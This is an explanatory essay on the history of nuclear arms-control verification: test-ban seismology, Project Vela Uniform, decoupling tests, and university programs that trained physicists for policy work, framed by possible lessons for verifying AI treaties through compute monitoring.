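# How physicists were trained for arms-control verification, and what a similar program for AI would require

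## What arms-control verification is and who does it

Arms control is military cooperation between potential enemies, who agree to limit, reduce or forgo certain weapons so that war becomes less likely, less destructive or less expensive to prepare for. Verification is how one party to such an agreement judges, from measurements, declarations and inspections, whether another is keeping it. Since the late 1950s, when the United States and the Soviet Union first discussed a ban on nuclear tests, the most ambitious verification has concerned nuclear weapons, and physicists have done much of the technical work. Ordinary physics departments did not prepare people for this work. Governments, foundations, universities, weapons laboratories and scientists' organisations paid for the research, teaching and apprenticeships that did.

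That history now interests people who want governments to agree on limits for artificial intelligence (AI) and need to know whether anyone could check compliance. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) argues that nuclear arms control is a useful precedent because it offers more than fifty years of international practice and over a dozen agreements with verification requirements, compared with two major ones in all other fields of arms control since the Second World War. It also forced states to handle problems that an AI agreement would raise again: guarding secrets, restricting companies as well as governments, and keeping track of a whole country's stock of things with both civil and military uses. Most of this interest centres on compute, the processing power, supplied mostly by specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Training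 a large model takes thousands of these chips, and inspectors can count chips but not ideas or code. Nuclear inspectors follow uranium and plutonium for a similar reason, since weapon-usable material is the hardest part of a bomb to acquire. But chips lack the rarity and radiation that make uranium and plutonium unusually easy to track. Baker also thought, in 2023, that states would accept less cost and intrusion for an AI treaty than for a nuclear one, though this could change if the dangers came to look more pressing.

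### Monitoring and verification

In everyday use, "verification" covers both collecting data and judging what the data show. Specialists call the collection "monitoring" and reserve "verification" for the judgement, which Ifft, in *Witness for the Prosecution*, places at the political level. This distinction limits what inspectors may say. Under the US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties, they could report an "ambiguity" but had no authority to declare a "violation", partly to keep their visits civil and partly because declaring one might require information that nobody could gather at one site on one day.

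The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), a briefing for the US Congress, divides the process into five parts: treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. A dispute of the 1980s went through all five. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences, required each side to put its large early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outward, so that they could not guide interceptors across the interior. In the early 1980s the United States detected the Soviet Union building such a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, consider it plainly a part of the early-warning network and useless for directing a missile defence. The United States still pursued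 the violation in full force, first in 1983 in the confidential commission that the two states had set up for such questions. The charge became public shortly after President Reagan had announced a missile-defence program that did not fit the treaty, and it gave his administration an answer to critics. The Soviet Union at first maintained that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, but later admitted the violation and returned to compliance.

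A physicist could say which way the radar faced and what it could do, but politicians decided whether to make an issue of it. No outside body could make that decision for them, because the bilateral treaties created no court or inspectorate. Each state examined its own evidence and reached its own conclusion.

### Why states want it settled before they sign

According to the Congressional Research Service, verification is meant to detect violations, deter them, and build confidence that the agreement is worth keeping. It deters violations largely by making them more difficult and less useful. A state that wants to hide forbidden missiles has to build or alter facilities to conceal them, and may trust the hidden weapons less.

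No one claims that a treaty can be verified perfectly. In the 1970s the American test was whether the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the threat. The Reagan administration called that standard inadequate and asked for "effective" verification, which would also catch smaller violations that called for a political response. In Senate testimony the two standards differed little. Paul Nitze, who had advised Reagan on arms control, told senators in 1988 that the new treaty on intermediate-range missiles gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence", and he attributed that confidence to the treaty's clear text as well as its inspections.

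States have to settle these matters early because most of the access comes from the treaty itself. A government can fly satellites over a rival without permission, but it cannot send inspectors or demand a list of missile bases unless the rival has agreed. The United States also has a domestic reason, since a president who submits a treaty to the Senate must attach a formal assessment of its verification (The Foreign Service Journal, 2009). Disagreement over verification can also determine what a treaty covers. The 1963 test ban still allowed underground explosions, in part because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on the number of on-site inspections.

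Some governments have decided that they could do without verification. The 2002 Moscow Treaty, which set a ceiling on American and Russian strategic warheads, had no verification provisions. Defense Secretary Rumsfeld argued that it needed none because it only recorded reductions that both sides intended anyway. Without such provisions, the two sides shared no definition of a countable warhead, so neither could have confirmed the other's total. Cold War sceptics argued that, however good the instruments, detecting a violation was worth little if the United States then lacked the will or the means to respond.

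### Satellites, declarations and visits

The oldest method is to observe a country from outside its territory. Treaties call a state's own satellites, radars and electronic listening posts its "national technical means". In the 1972 interim agreement on offensive missiles, known as SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to start building more fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles. Each checked the other entirely by national technical means, mostly satellite photographs. They also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or conceal forces from them. Remote sensing also includes instruments on the ground, such as seismometers that can detect an underground explosion from another continent.

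In a data exchange, each side tells the other what weapons it has. New START, the 2010 U.S.-Russian treaty, required each side to report the numbers, locations and technical characteristics of its weapons twice a year. According to the U.S. State Department, it also required 43 types of notification for changes between exchanges, including one for when a heavy bomber spent more than 24 hours outside its home country.

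In an on-site inspection, inspectors from the other side or an international body visit a place that an agreement covers. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes the most common kind under that treaty. The inspecting side arrived at short notice at a missile or submarine base, chose one missile, and counted its re-entry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads as they fall through the atmosphere. The host could cover the cones to hide their shape, as long as the inspectors could still count them. The inspectors then compared the count with the number the host had declared for that missile. Other treaties added baseline inspections at the start, visits to suspect sites, and permanent posts outside missile factories.

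Each method covers a weakness in the others. Satellites cannot count the warheads under a missile's nose cone, declarations can be false, and inspectors cannot be everywhere. For example, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left its factory at Votkinsk, so American satellite operators knew when and where to look. Verification is frequent, routine work. In 2020 the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* reported 328 inspections and 19,852 notifications since 2011.

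### The agreements

Seven arrangements recur in the history of the people who did arms-control verification. *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* (Gronlund, 2023) and *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describe the terms of most of them.

| Agreement | Date | What it limits | Main means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial (or Limited) Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | Bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water | Each state's own remote sensors |
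| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Signed 1974, ratified 1990 | Caps US and Soviet underground tests at 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tons of TNT | Seismic measurement and, in some cases, a sensor near the explosion |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1987 | Bans US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites, data exchange, inspections |
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) | 1991 | Limits each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers | The same, with more kinds of inspection and shared flight-test data |
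| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 1996, not in force | Bans all nuclear explosions | A worldwide sensor network; inspections only after entry into force |
| New START | 2010, expired February 2026 | Limits each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers | A simpler and cheaper version of the START system |
| Safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | From 1961; extended under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 | Keep nuclear material in civil programs out of weapons | Declarations, inspections, sampling, seals, cameras |

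Between 1963 and 1991 the superpowers went from watching each other at a distance to letting each other's officials count warheads on their bases. The change was uneven and sometimes followed a failure. Mayhew and colleagues write that IAEA inspectors had concentrated on the plants that states declared. In 1991 the world learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons program alongside those plants, and in 1997 the agency approved a new model agreement that gave inspectors wider access.

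### The jobs that need technical people

Building instruments for verification is harder than ordinary detector work because the instruments must satisfy both the host and the inspectors. When inspectors bring a radiation detector near a warhead, the host worries that the readings will reveal the design, and the inspectors worry that the host has tampered with the equipment or slipped in some other radioactive object. One type of detector accepts an object as a warhead if its gamma rays and neutrons fall within agreed ranges. If the ranges are too narrow, the result reveals design details, and if they are too wide, a fake can pass. To protect the design, builders use an information barrier, which is equipment that measures a secret object and shows the inspector only a yes or no. According to Mayhew and colleagues, laboratories have developed fairly mature versions of these systems, but no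 treaty has yet used one.

Data analysts, who may never go near a missile, sort images and signals, compare sources and decide which anomalies deserve attention. For the comprehensive test ban, planners laid out 337 facilities to detect explosions through rock, water and air and to check for radioactive particles, with a data centre in Vienna to help countries that cannot interpret the raw readings. Analysts also work out how a country might cheat. American negotiators based the inspection rules of the INF Treaty and START on scenarios of how the Soviet Union might hide missiles. This work can lead to alarmism, and Ifft remembers Cold War enthusiasts who mistook earthquakes for nuclear tests and pipeline fires for attacks on satellites.

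Inspectors count and measure on site. The physics is often modest (Baker notes that inspections under the US-Russian treaties mostly involved simple measurement), but the procedures are exacting and even specify what an inspector may touch. Inspectors have also brought this experience to negotiations, and both delegations that drafted New START included former START inspectors.

An adviser to a delegation tells diplomats what a method can detect, and tells engineers what the other side might accept. Mayhew and colleagues stress that the parties also bargain over which instruments to use, because each suspects the other's equipment of hidden functions. Advisers also work for the officials at home who decide whether to sign. In 1995 JASON, a group of senior scientists (then mostly physicists) that advises the US government, found no technical reason for the United States to stay out of a lasting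 test ban, provided it could withdraw in an emergency. Gronlund considers the study an important factor in President Clinton's decision to sign.

Independent critics check what governments tell the public. In *Verification* (1985), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Krass complained that secrecy and exaggeration harmed no part of arms control more. Enthusiasts boasted of satellites that could read car number plates, while alarmists invented evasion schemes that could defeat any sensor. An outsider who can do the calculations can help counter both. One person can also do more than one of these jobs. Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe were senior government advisers when they published the technical case against missile defence in *Scientific American* in 1968. President Johnson's science advisers had already made similar arguments in private and lost. In *Not just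 Oppenheimer* (2024), von Hippel credits the article with making the issue accessible to members of Congress.

### What a new physicist does not know

Someone who has just finished a doctorate in physics can usually follow the science in any of these jobs but has other gaps in their knowledge, of which treaty law is probably the least expected. Compliance depends on a treaty's exact wording. The comprehensive test ban forbids a nuclear explosion but not preparations for one, so even clear evidence that a state is preparing a test site would not justify a request for an inspection. Ifft warns in particular against the word "capability", which sounds like an accusation even though any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry has the capability to make biological weapons.

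Unlike laboratory physics, verification also involves an opponent. A treaty partner may choose the time, place and background noise to mislead, and estimating how likely that is takes some knowledge of what the partner would gain. The estimate changes with politics. American analysts of the 1980s assumed that Moscow would want to hide extra missiles. By 2010 most expected Russia's forces to shrink with or without a treaty, so the negotiators of New START could accept fewer safeguards.

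Secrecy conflicts even more directly with physicists' training, which teaches them to record everything and publish it. A good information barrier discards nearly all of the detector's measurements. Some evidence will come from intelligence services that refuse to explain how they got it. An adviser may know the answer to a question asked in a public meeting but not be allowed to give it.

Verification work also includes writing for officials. Mayhew and colleagues advise negotiators to explain complex systems in clear language that policymakers can use, with analogies if necessary. The writer also has to answer the questions officials have. A seismologist may report the size of an explosion with a margin of error, but a minister or a senator wants to know whether the other side could gain anything important before anyone noticed, and how sure the seismologist is of that.

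## How test-ban funding enlarged seismology

The first large program to build verification expertise was in seismology, the study of earthquakes and the waves they send through the ground. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, and underground tests were the hardest to police. An explosion in the air scatters radioactive dust that other countries can collect, but one deep in rock may leave no trace abroad except a faint tremor, the same size as those from thousands of earthquakes a year. Few governments had ever needed to tell explosions from earthquakes, and seismologists had little money to try.

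### Why seismologists could not tell a small test from an earthquake

The first wave to reach a distant station is the P-wave, a pulse of compression that travels through the earth. An explosion pushes rock outward on all sides, so the first movement at every station should be a push away from the source. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, pushing the ground in some directions and pulling it in others. A clear pull at even one station therefore shows that the event was an earthquake. The monitoring system that Eastern and Western experts outlined at Geneva in 1958 depended mainly on this test.

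Checking whether the ground's first movement is a push or a pull works badly for small events. That movement may be tiny, and the ground's constant slight trembling can hide it. In September 1957 the United States fired Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton underground test in Nevada, and the signal is hard to pick out from the noise on the record from Fairbanks, Alaska. An earthquake can also look like an explosion if there are no stations in the places where its first movement is a pull.

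Negotiators wanted to know how many seismic events a year would remain doubtful. To answer, seismologists had to know what size of earthquake an explosion of a given yield resembled, and before October 1958 they had measured only one underground test, Rainier. Kai-Henrik Barth reports in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998) that the United States fired further underground tests that month, five of which gave strong signals. A year later American and Soviet scientists drew different lines through the results, because the Soviet side left out the smaller explosions and recalculated some of the magnitudes. With M for seismic magnitude and Y for yield in kilotons, the American line was M = 3.65 + log₁₀ Y and the Soviet line was M = 4.2 + (2/3) log₁₀ Y.

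For a 1-kiloton test, the first formula gives magnitude 3.65 and the second gives 4.2. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so this difference greatly changed the estimate of how many earthquakes were larger than such a test. The Americans concluded that there were 25,000 a year, and the Soviet scientists eventually put the number at 3,000. The two formulas give the same magnitude at about 45 kilotons, so the dispute was mostly about small tests.

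Part of the disagreement came from the poor state of the science. There had been so few explosions, and the instruments were so uneven, that each side could defend its reading. Seismologists used three magnitude scales that did not quite match. The Soviet side discarded readings from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 km away as unreliable, while the Americans kept them. The Soviet scientists also argued that the standard American seismograph distorted the signal. Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the American delegation included both supporters and opponents of a test ban. He found no evidence in the records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments.

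According to the National Academies' *Early History of Seismic Networks and Instrumentation*, observatories had no accurate and reliable clocks until after the Second World War, and at the end of the war most still lacked properly calibrated instruments with a uniform response. Seismologists cannot safely compare signal sizes from stations that respond differently to the same wave. The field relied on a handful of dedicated workers. The National Academies' *Major Federal Earthquake Programs* puts all federal spending on earthquake research in 1957 at about $500,000.

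### The Berkner Panel

At the State Department's request, President Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, appointed a Panel on Seismic Improvement under the physicist Lloyd Berkner. Its twelve members included the seismologists Hugo Benioff, Frank Press, Jack Oliver and Carl Romney, the physicist Hans Bethe and the statistician John Tukey. Their task was to improve the Geneva system without adding any manned stations. They met for two days in January 1959, and the report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement (1959) lists thirteen ideas, of which the members thought four were within reach:

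- Study the slow waves that travel along the earth's surface. Earthquakes and explosions produce them in different proportions, and the panel estimated that this alone could identify at least a quarter of the earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton test.
- Put unmanned stations 170 km apart between the manned posts, which were to stand 1,000 km apart. Each manned post would need about 35 of them, at $10,000 to $30,000 apiece for the apparatus, before roads and maintenance.
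- Install 100 seismometers at each post instead of 10, which would make signals stand out from the noise 1.5 to 2.5 times better.
- Lower seismometers several thousand feet down boreholes. This might improve the detection of small signals tenfold, if engineers could keep the instruments working at that depth.

The panel also wanted sample stations built at once, and new instruments for the world's existing observatories within a year, even if the United States had to supply them alone. It argued that seismology had received weaker support than many other sciences, and that vigorous research was "certain to produce many improvements that cannot now be predicted". This was a reason to fund the whole discipline, including work with no obvious use in monitoring.

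The members acknowledged that all the estimates were based on Rainier and the 1958 tests. In January they also set aside the possibility that a state might try to hide its explosions, which they took up in March.

### Project Vela Uniform and its budget

On 2 September 1959 the Defense Department began a research program in response to the panel. It funded the program through the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA), an office founded the year before to pay for advanced military research. The whole effort to detect nuclear explosions was called Vela, and the part concerned with underground explosions was called Vela Uniform. In *Detection and Identification of Nuclear Explosions Underground (Project VELA UNIFORM)* (1962), Charles Bates, an official in ARPA's test-detection office, described Vela Uniform as part of the first full-fledged national effort to develop an arms-control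 technology.

Eisenhower announced a major expansion in May 1960. *Vela Uniform* (Bates 1961) put spending at $10 million in the first fiscal year and at a rate of about $66 million a year in the second, and called the program the country's largest earth-science project. Those figures are about $106 million and $700 million in 2024 dollars (the US consumer price index averaged 29.6 in 1960 and 313.7 in 2024).

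The $66 million was a rate of spending during one year, and other totals suggest that it did not last. The National Academies put all federal spending on seismological research at almost $30 million in 1961. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) gives $202 million for seismology over the whole period before 1970, or roughly $2 billion in 2024 prices. That sum would have lasted about three years at $66 million a year. Bates was probably counting test explosions and prototype stations that the other totals leave out. The growth was enormous on any of these counts. Barth writes that the Defense Department multiplied government funding for seismological research and development by more than 30 in the early 1960s, and that this turned a small academic discipline into a joint enterprise of universities, industry and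 the military.

Vela Uniform, the part of the Vela program that dealt with underground tests, began four years before the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which still allowed tests of that kind alone. The government was paying to find out whether it could verify a ban that might never exist. ARPA held a symposium on the program in October 1960, and its *Project Vela Proceedings of Symposium, October 1960* covers the layout of a worldwide network of stations. Popular accounts often present Vela as a check on the 1963 treaty, and DARPA's *Vela*, a page on the agency's own history, says that the program developed its sensors to support the treaty. This is a fair description of the Vela satellites but not of Vela Uniform.

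### Stations, contracts and students

The most lasting thing this funding bought was the Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network. The US Coast and Geodetic Survey, a civilian mapping agency, supplied observatories abroad with the same calibrated instruments, so seismologists could directly compare signals recorded in different countries. According to *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network* (2019), the network had about 115 stations at its peak in the early 1970s, spread over most of the non-communist world. Its designers shaped the instruments' response to pick up the surface waves of very small events, which was the first of the panel's four ideas. They could also learn from Columbia University's Lamont observatory, which had set up long-period seismographs in widely separated places in 1956 and 1957.

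Other money went to large arrays of seismometers, experimental explosions and private companies. In October 1961 the government hired United ElectroDynamics to run a data analysis centre until mid-1963, for $2,877,000 according to the cover of the firm's *Semi-Annual Technical Summary Report* (1962). Bates invited unsolicited proposals from companies, universities and other organisations, including foreign ones.

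The money helped universities support graduate students. The seismologist Charles Archambeau was in one of the largest classes ever to enter geophysics at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). In *Charles Archambeau*, an interview held by the American Institute of Physics, he recalled that most of his colleagues could not have afforded to go there on their own. Defense contracts supported them as research associates throughout graduate school. He named Don Anderson, Nafi Toksöz, Ari Ben-Menahem and several others among the graduate students, and said that almost every seismologist passed through Caltech as a student, postdoctoral researcher or visitor. Archambeau also worked for United ElectroDynamics, so the program paid for both his training and a job that used it. This is one man's memory of one strong department, and smaller departments may have done less well.

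ARPA's budget for seismic research fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, then recovered to $18 million by 1982. The universities' share was steadier, at around $6 million a year until 1983, with about $500,000 more from the Air Force. But that money bought less over time, because consumer prices in 1983 were about two and a half times their 1970 level.

### The muffled explosion

Some of the money paid for tests of decoupling, a way to cheat on a test ban. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes the rock around it and pushes it permanently outward, which makes a strong seismic signal. If the bomb hangs in the middle of a large cavity, the pressure on the walls can stay low enough for the rock to spring back after the blast, so much less energy leaves as seismic waves.

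In March 1959 the panel worked through the physics in a secret report, which Berkner (1959) sent to the White House with his *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian*. Once the cavity is big enough for the rock to spring back, enlarging it further does not change the signal. The members compared this theoretical signal with the movement measured at Rainier, where rock 110 metres from the bomb had shifted by 15 cm. They calculated that a cavity could weaken low-frequency waves, which travel furthest, by a factor of about 700. In a published study, scientists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, gave a maximum factor of 300, which American delegates defended at Geneva.

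Magnitude rises by one unit for every tenfold increase in ground movement, so a 300-fold reduction lowers it by log 300, or 2.48. By the American formula, a 5-kiloton test in solid rock has magnitude 3.65 + log 5 = 4.35, and the muffled version would have magnitude 1.87. An ordinary explosion of yield Y kilotons has that magnitude when 3.65 + log Y = 1.87, which gives a yield of 0.017 kilotons, or 17 tons of TNT.

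| Muffling factor | Drop in magnitude | Magnitude of a 5-kiloton test | Yield it appears to have |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.35 | 5 kilotons |
| 10 | 1.00 | 3.35 | 500 tons |
| 70 | 1.85 | 2.50 | 70 tons |
| 300 | 2.48 | 1.87 | 17 tons |

By the same arithmetic a 300-kiloton explosion, twenty times the Hiroshima bomb, would look like 1 kiloton.

The panel was confident only of a factor of "ten or more", and it listed several gaps in its theory. It did not know how much pressure rock could bear before deforming permanently, or how often rock contains cracks that would spoil the effect. For explosions in the air, its method also predicted a ground shock thirty times weaker than the actual one, a discrepancy the panel called a paradox. It recommended that the test-ban research include tests with chemical explosives and then with nuclear ones.

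The United States carried out the tests in a salt dome in Mississippi. In 1964 it fired Salmon, a 5.3-kiloton device packed tightly in the salt, and in December 1966 it fired the 0.38-kiloton Sterling in the cavity Salmon had left. Sterling's signal was about 70 times weaker than a packed explosion of the same size would have produced. That factor was less than a quarter of RAND's figure, but it would still make 5 kilotons look like 70 tons. The Soviet experts at Geneva had been further off. One had argued that a big cavity would have essentially no effect, and another that it might even strengthen the signal.

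The main obstacle to hiding a test by decoupling was the size of the cavity. The panel estimated that a 1-kiloton test needed a cavity 33 metres in radius, with a volume of 150,000 cubic metres. Washing it out of salt quickly would cost about a million dollars per kiloton in 1959 prices. A 300-kiloton test would need a cavity of 45 million cubic metres, and the builders would have to dig it and dispose of the salt unnoticed. Decoupling was therefore a much more plausible way to hide a test of a few kilotons than one of several hundred.

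### What seismology gained and what it gave up

Military money decided which questions seismologists could afford to study. ARPA wanted to detect smaller explosions, identify them, and locate them precisely enough for an inspection team to find the site. Archambeau said that students on defense contracts worked on problems of interest to the Defense Department and the CIA, among others. The danger earthquakes posed to people had lower priority. In 1965 a White House committee under Frank Press, who had served on the Berkner Panel, proposed a national program of earthquake research, but Congress did not create one until 1977, after a damaging earthquake in southern California in 1971.

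Vela Uniform's funding began to decline in 1964 as the program reached its research goals, and by 1967 total federal support for earthquake research was down to $7.4 million, about half of it for engineering. The National Research Council's *Responsibilities and Requirements of a Growing Science* (1969) credited Vela with much of the field's growth, but warned that the program's new direction was sharply reducing support for basic research and that the country could lose the seismologists it had just trained. Most of the report's committee members were university seismologists, who had an interest in saying so, but the budget figures support their account.

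The effect on openness was mixed. The Berkner Panel's January report was confidential and its report on concealment was secret, but RAND's version of the muffling theory appeared in the published record of a congressional hearing in 1960. Much of the program could not have worked in secret, because it relied on observatories in dozens of countries. Universities and two US government agencies jointly run the network's modern successor, which sends its data to anyone, free and in real time.

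Seismologists also got a far better picture of the earth. With more stations and matching instruments, they detected and located many more earthquakes, and the maps showed them concentrated in narrow belts. That pattern helped lay the foundation for plate tectonics, the theory that the earth's surface consists of large moving plates that meet along those belts. The pushes and pulls that were supposed to expose explosions also helped, because they show which way a fault has slipped. The 1969 committee named Vela as one cause of the field's growth, along with the search for oil and the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research campaign of 1957 and 1958. A later National Academies report estimated that seismologists were using at most about a quarter of the information in the network's records.

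Experts also moved from studying earthquakes to arms control. Lynn Sykes of Lamont studied natural earthquakes before he gradually began monitoring Soviet and later Chinese tests. In Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts*, he recalls that his papers began to attract attention in Washington in the 1980s and he took part in at least five congressional hearings. By then he was arguing, against considerable resistance, that seismologists could detect the tests a ban would forbid.

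## How university centres trained physicists for arms-control policy

The physicists who advised Eisenhower and Kennedy on nuclear weapons had mostly learned the subject by building them. By the early 1970s that generation was ageing, and Paul Doty and McGeorge Bundy worried that it would have no successors. Doty, a Harvard biochemist, had sat on a disarmament advisory committee under Eisenhower and then chaired a study group of American and Soviet scientists. The Ford Foundation began funding the group in 1963, according to *RG XXI-B*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' guide to the group's archive. Bundy had been a Harvard dean and Kennedy's national security adviser, and had run the Ford Foundation since 1966. According to Harvard lore, the two men sketched a plan for university arms-control centres on a napkin at a summer meeting in Aspen, Colorado.

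### The Ford grants

In March 1973 Ford's board set aside $4.5 million for research and teaching on international security and arms control, about $32 million in 2024 prices. Bundy, the foundation's president and a former Harvard dean, made the plan a personal priority and bypassed the usual procedures, so the money moved quickly. Harvard received the first and largest grant, $3 million. Cornell received $400,000 over five years. MIT and the Graduate Institute of International Studies in Geneva were also in the first round, and Stanford received a similar grant at about the same time.

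Universities received more from ARPA for seismology each year than Ford appropriated in total. But Ford was paying for people who could advise on arms control in general, including on whether a treaty was worth having.

Harvard used the money mainly for fellowships. It supported 11 graduate and postdoctoral fellows in 1973–74. By the following year it had 21 research fellows and a directing staff of four under Doty. More than 400 research fellows held fellowships there over the next 25 years, or about 16 a year, but that total covers every discipline, so it doesn't show how many were physicists. Cornell could afford much less. It already had a Peace Studies Program, founded in 1970 by the chemist Franklin Long, a former assistant director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Ford's money supported research there and a weekly seminar that still meets.

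### The apprenticeship at Princeton

Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security is the clearest example of how a physicist could become a policy analyst. Frank von Hippel, who had been a theoretical physicist at Stanford, founded it with Harold Feiveson in 1974 inside the School of Engineering and Applied Science. *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2021) traces his interest in policy to the student protests of the late 1960s, which led him to write a book on scientists in politics with one of his students. Several physicists who took his classes at Stanford also went into policy, including Ernest Moniz, later Secretary of Energy, and John Holdren, later President Obama's science adviser. In Columbia University's *Frank von Hippel Oral History*, he denies having influenced them and credits the Vietnam War, which he says made them question how they would spend their lives.

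The program hosts doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and established scientists, most of them physicists, for long visits. In recent years they have come from 14 countries, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan. They do not need a background in nuclear research. One physicist at the program's 2025 school wrote his doctorate on the surroundings of young stars, but switched fields after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. He now works on using antineutrinos, particles that escape through any shielding, to check that nobody is diverting uranium from submarine reactors.

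Newcomers learn by working on a current policy problem alongside a senior researcher. Mian and von Hippel (2023), in *Training Scientists for the Long, Global Struggle Against Nuclear Weapons*, call this an apprenticeship and say the collaborations often continue for years after the junior partner has left. The problem must be narrow enough for a physicist to solve and publish, and the answer must matter to somebody drafting a treaty.

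A good example comes from the proposed ban on producing more uranium and plutonium for weapons, the Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty. States would keep what they had already made, so an inspector who found highly enriched uranium would need to know whether it was older than the ban. The Princeton group showed that this was possible, as Hand reports in *Worriers and Optimists*, by measuring what the uranium has decayed into. The principle is simple. Purified uranium contains almost no thorium. One of its isotopes, uranium-234, has a half-life of about 245,000 years and decays into thorium-230, so each year about 2.8 of every million uranium-234 atoms turn into thorium. Over a few decades the growth is practically a straight line:

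age in years ≈ (thorium-230 atoms per million uranium-234 atoms) ÷ 2.8

If inspectors arrive ten years after the ban and find 14 thorium-230 atoms per million uranium-234 atoms, someone purified the uranium five years ago, during the ban, and its owner must explain why. A kilogram of weapon-grade uranium, about 1% of which is uranium-234, gains only about 28 micrograms of thorium-230 a year.

An apprentice also has to consider what the owner may have done to the uranium. A state that purifies old uranium for an innocent reason makes it look new. A cheat could add thorium-230 to new uranium to make it look old, but would also have to fake the amount of protactinium-231, which uranium-235 produces at its own known rate. Students in an ordinary physics course have no reason to consider either possibility.

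Junior researchers also saw what officials did with such work. Hand describes the Princeton researchers as extroverts who are quite willing to put on suits and go to Washington. Their most effective early argument was about money. Reprocessing plants extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, and that plutonium can be used in other reactors or in bombs. Von Hippel doubted that the security risk alone would stop anyone from building these plants, so he calculated what they would cost. He found that reprocessing would make economic sense only if uranium became dramatically more expensive. The Carter administration accepted the argument and the United States gave up reprocessing, though surely not only because of one group's analysis.

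Demand for this advice rose and fell with politics. After President Obama called for a cutoff treaty in a speech in Prague in April 2009, Alexander Glaser, a Princeton physicist, began getting calls from Washington for reports the group had already written. He gave the same briefings as before, but now the rooms were full. The group also brought in people who knew the other side of a negotiation, such as Hossein Mousavian, a former senior Iranian diplomat who joined in 2010. Von Hippel and Kurokawa say he helped the program make two significant technical contributions to the nuclear deal with Iran.

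### A journal and a summer school

Young physicists also needed colleagues and somewhere to publish. The journal *Science & Global Security* and the summer school both came out of conversations between von Hippel and Roald Sagdeev, a leading Soviet physicist, about the shortage of younger Russian scientists who knew anything about arms control. The journal began in 1989, with American and Soviet scientists on its editorial board, and publishes peer-reviewed technical work on arms control. A paper on dating uranium or counting warheads could therefore be reviewed and listed on a CV like any other physics paper.

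The first summer school met for eight days outside Moscow in September 1989, with the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology as co-organiser. Princeton held the second in 1990. The third met in Moscow in 1991 at the institute's new arms-control centre, and the fourth in Shanghai in 1992. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, then ran the meetings until 2020, when Princeton took them back. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security reports in *Princeton School on Science and Global Security* (2025) that more than 700 people from almost 50 countries have taken part since 1989, or around 20 a year.

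Participants present their own research, much of it on verification. In 2025 Christopher Fichtlscherer, a postdoctoral researcher at MIT who had visited Princeton as a graduate student, spoke about detectors that identify warheads by their radiation. He had found that natural ageing can push a real warhead's gamma rays outside the accepted range, and that several kinds of fake could imitate a real one. Others at the meeting were using cosmic rays to look inside casks of spent fuel, or modelling reactors whose fuel moves through the core as millions of loose pebbles, any of which could be diverted.

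### The first job

Physics departments were the obvious employers for these physicists but rarely wanted to hire them. "Unfortunately, physics departments do not see nuclear weapons policy analysis as physics," von Hippel said in Physics Today's *MacArthur Pumps Funds Into Science Policy Positions* (2003). He said that many physicists advised the government on such questions, but few taught them or did unclassified research on them at their own universities. He knew of no new American faculty appointment in the field since the end of the Cold War. Clifford Singer, who directed the arms-control program at the University of Illinois, said that scientists doing interdisciplinary work had difficulty getting tenure.

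So the first job was often another fellowship, followed by a post in a policy school, a government office, an international body or an advocacy group. Mian and von Hippel list these destinations but don't say how many people reached each. They also say that some of Princeton's doctoral graduates, postdoctoral researchers and visitors founded their own programs in the United States and abroad.

The American physicist Steve Fetter went through several of these institutions. He studied physics at MIT and took his doctorate in 1985 at Berkeley, where he worked with Holdren on the radiation hazards of fusion reactors. He held visiting fellowships at the Harvard and Stanford centres and at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. In 1988 he published a book on a comprehensive test ban and joined the University of Maryland's school of public policy. His papers in *Science & Global Security* include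 a method for estimating how much plutonium a reactor has made. In 1993 he went to the Pentagon for a year as special assistant to Ashton Carter, the assistant secretary for international security policy and a physicist who had directed the Harvard centre. From 2009 he worked in the White House science office under Holdren. In both government posts he worked under people from the same small network, and his visiting fellowships had kept him in it.

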